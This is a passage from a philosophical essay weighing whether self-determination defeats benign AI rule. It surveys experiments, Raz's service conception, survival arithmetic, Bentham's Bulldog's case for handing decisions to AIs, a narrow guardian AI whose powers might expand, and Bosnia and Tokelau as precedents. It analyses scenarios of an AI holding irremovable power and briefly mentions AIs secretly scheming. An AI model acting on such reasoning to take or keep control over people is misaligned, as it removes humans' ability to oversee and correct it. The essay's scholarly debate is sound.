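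Arneson also points out that an exam in politics or strategy can be neutral between moral views, but nobody knows how to design a neutral test of whether someone understands justice. The alternative is to give power to a party committed to a particular view of justice. Arneson calls this "the Bolshevik strategy" and notes its horrible record. He nevertheless imagines a party that follows the principles of the philosopher John Rawls in everything except democracy. It would hold a monopoly of power and use it to protect free speech, freedom of conscience and equal opportunity, and to improve the prospects of the worst off. Such a government would resemble benign AI rule, except that its rulers would be human. The example also shows that the makers of an AI ruler would have to give it some view of justice as well as competence.

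In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defend national self-government on instrumental grounds. Their argument concerns "encompassing groups", such as the Welsh or the Poles, whose shared culture affects many parts of life, from language and food to holidays and careers. People usually belong to such a group because they grew up in it, and membership requires no particular accomplishment. Their options and sense of identity depend on the group's culture, so they suffer if it decays or if others despise it. Self-government is often the best protection against this. Margalit and Raz give the group the right to decide whether it needs its own state, largely because its members are the best judges of that.

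One argument that self-government has intrinsic value is that people may need to express their membership of a group in political life. But members can often do so within a state they share with other groups, so the value of political participation doesn't show that each group must govern itself.

Margalit and Raz's theory gives a strong reason for independence when a nation's rulers neglect or persecute it, but most of that reason disappears under a benign AI. The AI could fund Welsh schools, protect Estonian from English and make sure that nobody sneered at either culture. It would also judge better than the Welsh whether their culture needed a state, which removes Margalit and Raz's reason for leaving that decision to the group. The only part of the case that might remain depends on a question of fact, which is whether members could respect their own culture, and win respect for it from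 others, without running their own institutions. If they could not, the AI could not protect the group's interests while keeping all the power.

### Experiments on having a say

Arneson's suggestion that a vote might improve people's lives without improving their laws is partly testable. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested a version of it in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Students played a game in groups of four, meeting one partner at a time. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. A player therefore earned more by defecting whatever the partner did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected.

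After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48, so that defecting against a cooperator would no longer earn more than cooperating. A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it did not count them, it told the players so and decided at random whether to impose the fine. Some groups therefore had a fine they had chosen, while others had the same fine imposed by the computer.

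In the next round, about 72 per cent of players cooperated in the groups that had chosen the fine, compared with about 50 per cent in the groups that had it imposed on them. This difference could arise partly because groups that vote for a fine contain more cooperative people, so the experimenters also compared players who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, about 82 per cent cooperated when the votes had counted and about 58 per cent when they had not.

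The same rule worked better when the players had chosen it, though the game was for small sums. The vote may have helped because it showed players that at least half of their group wanted the fine, which gave them reason to expect cooperation. If so, an AI could produce the same effect by publishing an honest survey of support for the rule. The computer in the experiment also ignored votes for no reason, and people might respond better to an AI that had governed well for years and explained its decisions.

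Benjamin Olken studied real decisions in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010). A development programme in Indonesia paid for small projects such as roads and wells, and each village proposed one general project and one chosen by its women. Olken randomly varied how 49 villages made the final choice. Some used the normal procedure, a meeting attended mainly by officials and representatives. Others held a plebiscite in which all adults could vote on the general project and only women could vote on the women's project.

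The two procedures led to similar kinds of project, although there was some evidence that under plebiscites the women's projects went to poorer parts of the village. But villagers who had held a plebiscite were far more satisfied, knew more about the project, expected to benefit more from it and were more willing to contribute labour or money.

Of all the evidence, this comes closest to the two-worlds test, because people valued similar outcomes differently depending on how the village had reached them. It does not show that self-government has intrinsic value. Greater satisfaction and willingness to help are results, which an AI could try to produce in other ways. Both groups of villages also governed themselves, whether by meeting or by ballot, so the experiment compares a wider share in self-government with a narrower one and is weak evidence about villages where an outsider decides everything.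 Still, people who care this much about whether they or their representatives choose the site of a well would probably mind losing the choice altogether.

In *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde compared youth suicide rates from 1987 to 1992 across nearly 200 Indigenous communities in British Columbia. The average rate was very high, but rates varied enormously among communities, and many had no youth suicides in those years. Chandler and Lalonde recorded which of six markers of what they called cultural continuity each community had: self-government, a history of pursuing land claims, local control of schools, local control of health services, local control of police and fire services, and buildings set aside for cultural use.

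Of the study's six markers, self-government had the strongest association with low youth suicide rates. The study counted a community as self-governing if it had secured in law a large measure of economic and political independence. Communities with self-government had about 18 youth suicides per 100,000 young people each year, compared with 121 in communities without it. The rate was about 138 in communities with none of the six markers, while those with all six had no youth suicides during the study period.

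These differences are very large, but they are only correlations. A community with trusted leaders, steady incomes and little conflict may be better able both to win self-government and to keep its young people safe. Self-government also tended to come with the other markers, which makes its effect hard to separate from theirs. Chance is another possible explanation, because only a small minority of young people lived in self-governing communities. In a group of 1,000, a single death in five years is an annual rate of 20 per 100,000, so one or two more deaths would have changed the result a great deal. The team found a similar overall pattern in data for 1993 to 2000, which makes chance less likely but does not rule out the other explanations.

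Even if self-government did save lives, it may have done so because of what these communities had suffered. Canadian governments had taken their land, banned some of their ceremonies and sent their children to boarding schools that tried to make them forget their languages. Regaining control may help people recover from such treatment in a way that it would not help people who had never experienced it, and a benign AI would not have treated anyone this way.

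The three studies support Arneson's view that having a say can have benefits besides better laws, though only the first two are experiments. If a benign AI could make people just as cooperative, satisfied and healthy without letting them govern themselves, the studies would give no reason to object to its rule. If it could not, serving people's interests would require it to return power to them, and a well-meaning AI would do so. Such evidence can therefore count heavily in favour of self-government, but it cannot establish step 4.

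### The usual case for democracy after advanced AI

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) asks whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy will survive advanced AI and the settlement of space. It concludes that most will, and that some will become stronger. All the arguments it considers, including five for democracy, are about results. It does not assume that the AI is benign.

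One argument for self-government is that voters collectively know more than any of them does alone. The eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, a majority is more reliable than one voter. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among three people will be correct about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Salib accept that this argument will weaken, because new technology should make individual predictions very accurate. A vote would add little to the judgement of an adviser that is nearly always right.

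They think the argument from public goods will hold up better. A leader who depends on a hundred generals can buy their loyalty with a billion dollars, or ten million each. A leader who needs the votes of fifty million people could give them only twenty dollars each, so even an unkind one will do better by spending the money on roads, schools or research that benefit everyone. But a benign AI does not need anybody's support to stay in power, and it provides roads and schools because it wants to, so elections would not improve its incentives.

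Democracy can also make promises credible. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may offer to share their wealth, but both sides know the rich could withdraw the offer once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise much harder to break, and so makes revolution less likely. Goldstein and Salib argue that this could matter even more in future if cheap, destructive weapons made revolt more dangerous. This benefit matters much less if the ruler keeps its promises without being threatened and no revolt could succeed.

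According to the argument from error correction, voters don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. In their view, this argument may become stronger with advanced technology, which makes the future harder to predict and bad policies easier to entrench, for instance under a dictator who lives for centuries. A peaceful way to change course then becomes more valuable. In a real decision about whether to hand over power, this is probably the best of the five arguments. But the AI in the scenario makes no serious mistakes, so voters would have little to correct.

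Goldstein and Salib write that public policy "cannot rest on the assumption of a perfect AI overlord". They are right, but the two-worlds test is not a policy proposal. Anyone who defends self-government only as protection against error should still accept that a reliable enough AI would make it unnecessary.

Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that democracy lets people with different values compromise and argue, perhaps improving their moral views along the way. They expect more disagreement in future, when the population may include AIs and enhanced humans as well as ordinary people. An AI could design compromises too, and might find ones that no parliament would think of. But it is less clear what competence means where reasonable people disagree about what matters. If a town must choose between preserving its old harbour and giving its children a safer place to live, there may be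 no single correct balance for the AI to find. The people could then decide for themselves without getting a worse result, and the AI's superior knowledge would not explain why it should decide instead.

Goldstein and Salib discuss a related case, in which an AI thinks about ethics for the equivalent of millions of years and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Society could force everyone to obey these conclusions, or the AI could argue for them in public like anyone else, with no special power to put them into effect. They call the second option liberal and admit that the AI might struggle to persuade people. A defender of authorship would also favor this option, but can give a reason that holds even if the AI is right.

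They give no reason to value self-government apart from its results, and their own arithmetic shows why such a reason might matter. They imagine a small group with good morals that could end democracy and steer society indefinitely. Success would give the future half of its greatest possible value, but the chance of success is only 20 per cent, so the plan is worth 10 per cent. Liberal democracy would certainly achieve 45 per cent, so they prefer it. By the same calculation, a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success would be worth 47.5 per cent, and they would have to choose the coup. Anyone who would still refuse must either distrust the numbers or think that self-government has a value the calculation omits.

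## Whether the benefits of AI rule could outweigh the loss of self-government

Even if self-government is valuable apart from its results, people might be right to give it up for something better. Whether they should accept benign AI rule depends on how valuable self-government is compared with the benefits the AI would bring, and on whether they could get most of those benefits while still making their own laws.

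### Three weightings

An AI might offer a country a single benefit in exchange for ruling it permanently. The benefit could be slightly fairer taxes than any parliament could achieve, an end to war and most disease, or rescue from a disaster that would otherwise kill all the inhabitants.

Anyone who thinks self-government always wins has to refuse all these offers. Amodei's advice never to sacrifice self-determination for safety has this consequence if he means it literally, and so does Nkrumah's slogan that his followers preferred self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity. But Nkrumah could expect Ghanaians to survive the danger, whereas a people that refuses rescue from extinction will soon lose its self-government too. The view is also hard to defend when the loss of self-government is small. If an AI could save ten thousand lives a year by taking permanent control of the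 traffic lights, a government that refused in order to keep that control would be making a terrible mistake. A defender could reply that only self-government as a whole has absolute priority, but would then have to explain why no benefit could justify giving up the whole when a large enough benefit could justify giving up each part.

Others may think that self-government outweighs the benefits of AI rule only until the stakes pass a threshold. Similarly, many people would not kill an innocent person to save five others but might do so to save a million. On this view, a people should refuse an AI that offers fairer taxes and accept one that prevents extinction, while an offer to end war and disease is a hard case. Lazar's allowance for emergency powers fits this view well. Critics complain that nobody can say where the threshold lies. But a vague threshold can still settle clear cases, just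 as midnight is clearly night even though nobody can say at what minute evening becomes night. A harder problem is that a threshold for certain disaster doesn't tell people what to do about a one per cent chance of disaster, which is the kind of danger they usually face.

Self-government might instead be one good among others. A people might give it up for enough prosperity, as a family choosing a house might give up a large garden for a shorter commute. Every benefit then counts, including fairer taxes, and small benefits to billions of people could together outweigh the loss. Someone who dislikes this result can give self-government so much weight that no realistic tax reform would outweigh it. But small benefits would still count for something, whereas a threshold excludes them however many people enjoy them.

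The threshold view probably comes closest to how most people would react to the three offers. It supports step 5 of the objection against an AI that merely improves the tax system, but not against one that is the only way to prevent extinction. Only someone who holds that self-government always wins can say that nothing outweighs it without first asking what the AI offers.

### Authority as a service

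Joseph Raz, who defended national self-government with Margalit, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority of any kind is a service to the people under it. On this "service conception", a ruler has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following its orders than by relying on your own judgement.

A family crossing a wide bay at low tide has good reason to reach the far shore alive. The sands shift, and a local guide knows where they are soft. The family will cross more safely by following her directions than by choosing their own route, so she has authority over which way they go. They should follow her instructions instead of their own guesses, because a compromise between the two might lead them into quicksand. Her knowledge of the sands doesn't give her authority over unrelated decisions, such as what they name their baby.

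Raz recognised an exception, which he later called the independence condition. Nobody gains authority by being a better judge in matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an example.

Under human governments, the service conception limits authority mainly because officials often know less than the people they govern. Raz thought that a government's authority could vary from person to person, so an expert on drugs might have no reason to defer to officials about which drugs are safe. Nobody knows more than the AI in the scenario, so only the exception limits its authority. The AI has authority over whichever of a people's common affairs the exception doesn't cover, and if the exception covers all of them, the AI has no authority over them, however wise it is.

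A defender of AI rule may say that the exception doesn't apply to politics, because no citizen of a democracy decides the tax rate for herself, and if she loses the vote, she has to follow other people's judgement anyway. Renzo's account suggests a reply. If people have an interest in shaping their lives together as well as alone, the exception can apply to public matters where it is more important that they decide together than that they decide correctly. A country's citizens might choose a dull national anthem, for example, but a better one from an outside expert would hardly be an improvement. The exception doesn't cover every public matter, since few people think it is more important for citizens to judge the safety of a vaccine themselves than for someone to judge it correctly.

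Most political decisions are less clear-cut than those about anthems or vaccines. Whether the exception covers them seems to depend on how bad a mistake would be and who would suffer from it. For example, a people has a better claim to make its own mistakes about pensions than about nuclear waste that could poison its neighbours' rivers. The exception then works much like a threshold set separately for each kind of decision. On this reading, an AI could have authority over how to contain a deadly virus but not over what schools teach. The service conception would support benign AI rule only if almost every public matter fell outside the exception.

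The philosopher Stephen Darwall made a more basic objection, that someone has no right to give you orders merely because you would do better by following them. The family would be foolish to ignore a stranger on the beach who knew the sands, but the stranger would have no right to force them to follow her. If Darwall is right, Raz's theory can show when people should follow an AI, but not whether it may rule them. The theory also gives the AI no right to be irremovable, since the family can have excellent reasons to obey a guide whom they hired and could dismiss.

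### The odds of survival

Deciding correctly matters most when a mistake could kill everyone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a self-governing world runs a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and that benign AI rule would cut the risk to 0.01 per cent. The chance of surviving a century would then be about 90.5 per cent under self-rule (0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 99.0 per cent under AI rule (0.9999¹⁰⁰).

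If a surviving, self-governing world has a value of 1, and losing self-government removes a share *L* of that value, then self-rule is worth 0.905 and AI rule is worth 0.990 × (1 − *L*). Self-rule is better only if *L* is more than about 8.6 per cent.

| Period | Chance of survival under self-rule | Chance of survival under AI rule | Loss of value at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6% |
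| 1,000 years | 36.8% | 90.5% | 59% |
| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 36.8% | 99.99% |

Someone who thinks that losing self-government would remove a fifth of the world's value should therefore choose self-rule for the next century but AI rule for the next thousand years. If self-rule is riskier than AI rule by a constant amount, then over a long enough period the added risk outweighs any value placed on self-government that is less than absolute.

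These figures are large partly because they count only the world that exists at the end of the period. A people that governed itself happily for 900 years and then died out would add nothing to the thousand-year sum. If each year that humankind survives counts equally instead, the break-even loss falls to about 4.4 per cent for the century and 34 per cent for the thousand years.

The assumption that self-rule will always be ten times as dangerous as AI rule matters even more. Suppose that self-governing peoples, perhaps with the help of AI advisers, learned to reduce their yearly risk to 0.01 per cent after thirty years. Even if only the world at the end counts, the break-even loss would be about 2.7 per cent for both the century and the thousand years, because the two worlds would be equally safe from the thirtieth year on. Anyone who appeals to the distant future to justify AI rule must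 therefore argue that people could never learn to govern themselves safely, and not just that they do it badly now.

The calculation also ignores that a self-governing people can choose AI rule later, while people under an AI they cannot remove cannot return to self-government. On the original figures, delaying AI rule by ten years would reduce the chance of survival by about 0.9 per cent in relative terms. That reduction might be worth accepting to find out whether advisers can make self-rule safer, but delay would be much too dangerous if the threat were a war likely to start next month.

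Finally, the sum counts the loss of self-government only as something that makes the world less good. If peoples have a claim to govern themselves, an AI that takes power without their agreement also wrongs them, and wrongs don't simply add up with benefits. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, even though this would save four lives on balance. Someone who accepts a threshold can say that the sum becomes relevant only once the danger is grave enough, but they can't use the sum to decide whether a yearly risk of one in a thousand is grave enough.

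### Keeping control or handing it over

People in the AI industry disagree about how much weight to give human control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed a statement, published by the company on 30 November 2026, that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control of the future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and that they want every leading AI company to make the same commitment.

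Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies could relax these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the AI was doing. Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be or who would enforce it.

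Altman and Brockman's most relevant argument is that even if AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had the aims its makers intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They may mean that nobody could check that the AI was still aligned, which is a worry about results and doesn't apply if AI rule is benign. Or they may mean that losing control would be bad even if the AI never did anything wrong. Only the second reading supports the objection from self-determination, and it is unclear from the quotation which one they intended.

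Their commitment to control, though it sounds unconditional, responds to a less drastic choice. They would give up the benefits of superintelligence, but they expect less powerful AI to go on producing new medicines and better defences against cyberattacks. They do not say what they would do if only an uncontrollable superintelligence could prevent extinction. Human control is also different from self-government. If one government controlled all the world's AI, humans would still be in control, but most peoples would not govern themselves.

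*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues instead that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. Forethought published the essay as a personal guest post by Matthew Adelstein, a visiting scholar there who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. Human evolution was not directed at making people good, but developers can aim for virtue when they design an AI. A superintelligence would also cope better with problems such as dividing up the resources of space, and could respond to threats that develop too fast for any human committee to handle.

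Bentham's Bulldog worries most about moral mistakes. Nearly every past society did terrible things that it considered normal, so this one probably does too. Future mistakes could be far larger if, for example, people created vast numbers of conscious digital minds and ignored their suffering. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants to hand power to AIs that keep revising their moral views rather than preserve the values of the 2020s. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming and are good at moral philosophy. The AIs should also have coherent preferences, be far more intelligent than people and have shown good judgement in less important work, such as running a company.

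Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that democratic participation has only instrumental value, and points out that nobody wants a public vote on which cancer treatments to develop. But with cancer treatments, being right clearly matters more than having a say, so the example doesn't show much about decisions on schools or the balance between work and leisure.

A better argument is based on the number of beneficiaries. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that AI decision-making could benefit billions of digital beings for every human who lost a say in government. Taking away one person's vote would be worth it if it prevented a war that wiped out a continent, and anyone who thinks large enough benefits can outweigh the loss of self-government should probably agree. The argument is also stronger because the beneficiaries are not the people who would otherwise decide, and people's claim to make their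 own mistakes is weakest when others suffer from them. But it justifies only as much AI power as the digital minds need. If a law against tormenting them, enforced by an AI, would protect them just as well, their protection is no reason to let the AI set taxes too.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that the handover could happen within liberal democracy. If digital minds deserve political rights and there are enough of them, they will eventually win every election, and people could prevent this only by refusing them the vote. This is a serious challenge to any people that wants to govern itself while excluding others who live under its laws. But a right to vote doesn't determine which political community one should vote in, as the imagined annexation of Libya showed. Digital minds might have a claim to govern themselves in their own communities. There is also a risk of manipulation, because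 anyone able to create billions of digital voters could use them to create electoral majorities.

Many people would prefer that AIs advise and humans keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is fair if the only aim is to win, and Raz would agree that mixing one's own guesses with an expert's instructions makes the result worse. But someone who plays chess for pleasure would not want Carlsen to take over the game, even though he would play better.

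Bentham's Bulldog has a better reason for doubting that advice is enough, which is that people often ignore moral advice. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it, and they might pay as little attention to an AI that told them to care about wild animals. So the benefits that most require AI rule are the ones that people would reject if they had a choice. By contrast, people already want to avoid extinction, so they have a strong motive to listen to a trustworthy adviser about it. Rivalry between countries may still stop them from acting on its advice.

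The essay is more moderate than its title suggests. Under one proposal, humans would have full control of the solar system and AIs would decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Estonians would still elect a parliament, but would lose a share in decisions about distant galaxies. Bentham's Bulldog also says that an early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. As long as people could really use that process to take back power, they would have delegated their authority rather than given it up.

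### Bosnia's High Representative

A people in danger might accept outside rule for a limited time. Bosnia and Herzegovina has had a partial form of such rule since the 1995 Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people. The agreement created the office of the High Representative, a foreign diplomat who oversees the peace. In December 1997, the Peace Implementation Council, the group of states and organisations that supports the office, met in Bonn and endorsed a much wider reading of the High Representative's powers. These "Bonn powers" allow the High Representative to impose laws and remove public officials (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026).

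Some of the early decisions did a lot of good. Car number plates had shown which side's territory a driver came from, so people were afraid to cross the wartime front line. In 1998 the High Representative introduced plates that did not show where a driver came from, and people could travel more safely. It is hard to believe this did much damage to Bosnians' self-government, since fear had kept many of them out of a common political life. But High Representatives also used their powers on a much larger scale. In June 2004, Paddy Ashdown removed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in a single day.

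Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin criticised the whole system in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), whose title compares the High Representative to the British rulers of India. They complained that the office could interpret its own mandate, so its legal powers had no real limit. It could dismiss a president or a judge without independent review, and it answered to no elected institution in Bosnia. Powers that might have been defensible in the postwar emergency had become an ordinary way of making law. Knaus and Martin wanted Bosnians to take back responsibility for governing the country.

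Most of this criticism concerns the lack of checks on fallible human beings, so it applies less to a ruler that makes no serious mistakes. But outside rule can weaken self-government even when the ruler makes no mistakes. If politicians know that the High Representative will impose a necessary but unpopular reform, they can vote against it, keep their supporters happy and still get the reform. They have little reason to compromise with their opponents. A perfectly wise High Representative would create the same temptation, perhaps a stronger one, because the politicians could rely on the reform being good.

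The powers have also lasted much longer than the emergency. In 2008 the Peace Implementation Council set five objectives and two conditions that Bosnia had to meet before the office could close, but the office was still open eighteen years later. Christian Schmidt, who had used the powers to change the electoral rules, announced in May 2026 that he would resign as High Representative. Spahic (2026), in *Europe and US clash over name*, reports that the council failed to choose a successor in early June because the United States and the European Union countries could not agree on one.

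The US embassy had meanwhile called for a review of the international presence. Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member of the country's presidency, responded by calling for the office to close, according to Oslobođenje's *Cvijanović podržala SAD i zatražila ukidanje "tzv. bonskih ovlasti" u BiH* (2026). Čavrag's *Krišok* (2026) reports that in July the acting High Representative, the American diplomat Louis Crishock, said he was using all the powers of the office, including the Bonn powers. A third meeting, on 14 July, also failed to produce a successor, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Vijeće za provođenje mira u BiH i dalje bez dogovora*.

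Closing the office might not have given every Bosnian more self-government. Many Bosniaks, who are mostly Muslim, wanted it to keep its powers because they feared that Bosnian Serb leaders would use their new freedom to break up the state. But nearly thirty years after the conference in Bonn, foreign governments were still deciding whether Bosnians were ready to do without the office. A benign AI would be more honest and consistent than these governments, but it would still be judging when its own rule should end. Stilz gives this task to an impartial body so that rulers don't decide when their own rule ends.

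### A guardian with one task

Most of the great benefits people hope to get from a superintelligence don't seem to require it to govern them. An AI can discover a cure for a disease without the power to write criminal law. Keep The Future Human, which argues against building superintelligence, claims that people can get "huge utility" from narrow systems, from passive "oracles" that only answer questions, and from general systems no more capable than humans. An AI adviser could help people make better laws if they were willing to follow its advice. The strongest case for giving an AI power of its own is that it could prevent disasters that one reckless government or laboratory could inflict on everyone, because even excellent advice would not stop someone determined to ignore it.

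A narrow guardian would be an AI whose only power was to prevent disasters that could cause human extinction. It could stop a nuclear attack or the release of an engineered virus, but could not decide whether a coastal town should build a wall or move inland. Suppose full AI rule would reduce the yearly risk of extinction to 0.01 per cent. If the guardian did the same, full rule would offer no additional safety. If the guardian left a yearly risk of 0.02 per cent, the chance of surviving a century would be about 98.0 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent under full rule. If this added safety were its only advantage, full rule would be better only if it removed less than about 1 per cent of the value the world would have under the guardian.

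Even someone who cared only about self-government would have a reason to want such a guardian. On the illustrative figures, peoples without one could expect about 630 years of self-government in the next thousand, because they would probably die out before the thousand years ended. With a guardian that kept them as safe as full AI rule would, they could expect about 950 years of nearly complete self-government, whereas under full AI rule they would have none.

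The guardian would take some decisions away from people, but perhaps none that any one nation had a right to make alone. Estonia, for example, should not decide by itself whether to risk an engineered plague that could kill the rest of the world. This argument is less convincing when all of humanity wants to take a risk together. People might knowingly accept a slightly more dangerous world in return for freer scientific research, and there may be no correct answer to how much danger is worth accepting. A human assembly could set the acceptable level of risk and leave the guardian to enforce it.

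But a guardian may need more power than its narrow task suggests. To prevent anyone from making a deadly virus, it might have to inspect every biology laboratory and monitor everyone who buys certain equipment. To prevent a nuclear war, it might have to intervene in the disputes that could lead to one. If it could decide for itself what its task required, its power could grow much as the High Representative's did after Bonn, even if it always acted in good faith. A written list of forbidden acts would limit this growth, especially if a human court interpreted it. That would work only if the guardian obeyed the court, since nobody could force it to.

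Limiting the guardian to a few decisions wouldn't necessarily reduce how much people need to trust it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and treats both as matters of degree. Its example is a government that lets AIs automate AI research and puts them into the armed forces without strong evidence that they are safe. Even if humans still made all the decisions, they would have trusted the AIs with their lives. A guardian able to stop every army could also conquer every country, so people would need almost as much evidence of its good intentions as for a full ruler.

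Such a guardian would still dominate people in Pettit's sense, and they would have to accept that in return for safety. But they would continue to write their own tax laws, run their own schools and decide whether to move their towns.

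## Whether a people may choose to be ruled by an AI

A people with collective self-determination may choose its own political form. It can set up a republic, keep a king or merge with its neighbour, so it seems free to choose an AI ruler too. Anyone who stopped it in the name of self-determination would be overriding the people's own decision. When a people wants AI rule, self-determination therefore appears to be a reason to allow it.

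A people that validly votes for AI rule could still lose something by it, just as someone who willingly sells a childhood home does. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, gives the example of an employer who tells an assistant to make a wide range of decisions, including important ones. The assistant wrongs nobody by making them, but Slater thinks the employer may still feel that something is missing, even if the decisions are the ones the employer would have made. Whether a vote for AI rule could at least keep that rule from wronging the people depends on what the voters give up and whether they can take it back.

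### How many people would choose it

Some people say they would like an AI to govern them. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, discusses a 2021 survey in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. So did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. Those answers are now dated, because the survey preceded ChatGPT and few respondents had talked to a capable AI.

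Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a newer American survey, in which 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 considered a more drastic proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control most public policy. Of these, 41 per cent were in favour, 49 per cent were against and 10 per cent were unsure. Slightly fewer, 36 per cent, would let an AI determine people's rights, including those to speech and religious practice. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that sponsored the poll, attributed the support to disillusionment with existing institutions. The question on public policy, which The Washington Times (2025) prints in full, began "If AI continues to improve", so the support was conditional on further progress in AI.

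People may think an AI would make better decisions without wanting it to decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and found that 36.6 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But the participants strongly favoured AI that would help them make their own informed choices. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* found a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, where the public accepts members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resists them delegating decisions to it.

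The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so they don't show whether support is rising. The questions about replacing politicians also didn't mention a ruler that nobody could ever remove. Lechterman suggests that people might feel alienated from a world whose laws they did not make themselves, but accepts that many would tolerate this in exchange for much less injustice. If so, a real vote for AI rule is possible, at least in some countries.

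### Independence, association or integration

International law already addresses peoples who might choose to live under someone else's government. The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960), adopted as Resolution 1541, gives a dependent territory three ways to reach full self-government. It can become independent, enter into free association with an independent state, or integrate with one.

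A people must choose free association voluntarily, through an informed and democratic process. They write their internal constitution without outside interference and can change their status later. Integration does not let them change their status later, but its conditions are stricter. The two peoples must have equal citizenship and an equal chance to take part in the executive, the legislature and the courts. The people being integrated must also vote for integration by universal adult suffrage, with full knowledge of what will change.

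Benign AI rule satisfies neither set of conditions. A people in free association may leave, and a people that integrates into a larger state gets an equal share in governing it, but the AI's subjects could neither leave nor get an equal share in governing.

A defender of AI rule can reply that these principles apply only to dependent territories. A country that is already independent may rewrite its constitution as it likes, and Resolution 1541 does not forbid it to abolish elections. That is correct, so the resolution is only an analogy, but the reasons for its safeguards apply more widely. A people may vote under pressure or misunderstand what it is voting for, and a right to leave or a share in the new government gives it some way to correct the mistake.

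The resolution also requires a people to have reached "an advanced stage of self-government" before it integrates with another state. This can be reconciled with the rule on inadequate preparation in Resolution 1514 if a people needs no particular preparation to claim self-government but a good deal to give up a separate government permanently.

### Tokelau's two votes

Tokelau consists of three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 inhabitants, and New Zealand has administered it since 1926. In February 2006 its people voted on self-government in free association with New Zealand. Scoop's *Tokelau Votes To Retain Status Quo* gives the result as 349 in favour and 232 against. The change won about 60 per cent of the valid votes but needed two-thirds, so it fell 39 votes short.

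Tokelau voted again in October 2007, and 446 of the 692 valid votes, or 64.4 per cent, favoured self-government, according to UN News' *Tokelau narrowly rejects self-government option in UN-supervised ballot*. If sixteen more of those voters had said yes, Tokelau would have changed its status.

Most voters supported the change both times, so saying simply that Tokelauans chose to keep New Zealand would be misleading. In 2007, 446 voted for the change and 246 against, which fell short of the required two-thirds. But Tokelau's own representative body, the General Fono, had set that requirement, so the people had decided by a rule from their own institutions. UN monitors called the 2007 vote fair and credible.

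Their reasons are less reassuring. The New Zealand Herald's *Tokelau votes to stay with NZ* reports that many islanders said their people lacked the skills to run a nation. They also distrusted New Zealand's assurances that it would keep paying, although the proposed treaty would have secured its support. But a UN monitor pointed out that Tokelau already managed its own budget, public services, shipping and telecommunications. Tagimamao Melanie Puka Bean, a Tokelauan scholar interviewed in PMN News' *Realm relations in focus as Tokelau-NZ marks 100-year history* (2026), thinks the voters "weren't super clear" about the consequences of either choice.

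Even so, New Zealand does not seem to wrong Tokelauans merely by staying after such votes. Tokelauans run most of their own affairs, while New Zealand is responsible for defence, international obligations and managing the surrounding fishing zone, according to the New Zealand foreign ministry (MFAT) page *Tokelau*. The islanders can also vote again. The UN General Assembly's *Question of Tokelau*, adopted after a UN mission visited in 1986, noted that the people the mission consulted wished to keep their present status, and reaffirmed their "inalienable right" to self-determination. A people can decline to use such a right for decades without losing it. Tokelau and New Zealand revived their talks on self-determination in 2022, and the public broadcaster RNZ reports that the islanders will learn about the options before deciding whether they are ready for a third referendum.

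A recent dispute shows why it matters that Tokelauans can vote again. Early in 2026 Tokelau lost its place in a scheme through which Pacific countries sell fishing days to foreign vessels, and which had been earning it about US$8 million a year. Minutes quoted in PINA's *New Zealand closes down Tokelau self-governance* (2026) suggest that New Zealand wanted to take over management of the fishing zone. New Zealand denies having taken more control, according to PINA's *Tokelau fisheries row* (2026). Whichever account is right, Tokelauans who have lost confidence in New Zealand can campaign for another vote, whereas people who had chosen an AI they could not remove could only complain to it.

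Tokelau's votes therefore support only the conclusion that a people may freely keep an outside ruler with limited powers while it remains able to change its mind. They are not a precedent for giving up that ability.

### Selling oneself into slavery

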